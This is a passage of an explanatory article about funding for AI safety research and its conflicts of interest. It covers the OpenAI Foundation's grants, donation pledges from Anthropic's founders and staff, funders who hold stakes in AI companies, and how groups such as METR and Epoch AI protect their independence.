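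The OpenAI Foundation said it would commit $25 billion to health research and to "AI resilience", which includes protection against dangers from AI. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in early grants to 208 American nonprofits, mainly community groups rather than AI safety researchers. That was about 0.02 per cent of the $200 billion figure that Altman mentioned at the trial. A private foundation with $200 billion in assets would normally have to pay out roughly $10 billion a year, but this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it files its tax returns as a public charity.

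The foundation may already have given much more in 2026, as Manifund expected. But until it discloses the recipients and amounts of its AI resilience grants, outsiders cannot tell how much has reached safety research or whether any has gone to OpenAI's critics.

The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success. If a grantee found a serious flaw in OpenAI's products, reporting it could reduce the value of the foundation's stake. The foundation's board and the company's are identical except for one person, according to Local News Matters. The best sign of independence would be a record of funding researchers who criticise OpenAI and renewing their grants afterwards.

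Anthropic's founders and staff could become another very large source of funding. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that Anthropic had committed to matching the employees' donations. These are pledges, and Amodei did not say how much money charities had received. The donors may also choose causes unrelated to AI, such as global health.

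In February 2026 Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. The gift paid for advocacy, and Anthropic had a direct interest in the laws the group wanted to influence.

Some of the field's funders already had money in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. Both had funded AI safety for years before that, so the investment does not explain why they give. But two of the field's main patrons have had a financial interest in a company whose safety their grantees may need to assess. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

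### How recipients protect themselves

Some organisations, like FLI, refuse gifts from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. Not taking payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release.

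Other organisations accept the money but limit what the funder can control. After the dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI said it was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have, so that it could check the company's scores independently. A research group can also insist on naming its funders and publishing its results without their approval. A group can get these terms most easily before it has hired staff who depend on the grant, or when it has reserves.

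A ban on company money does not cover money from the companies' shareholders. A group that refuses a grant from Anthropic may still accept one from a shareholder such as Tallinn or Moskovitz, and if Anthropic's employees fulfil their pledges to donate, many more donors will be shareholders. To avoid shareholders' money as well, the group would have to turn down most of the largest funders in AI safety.
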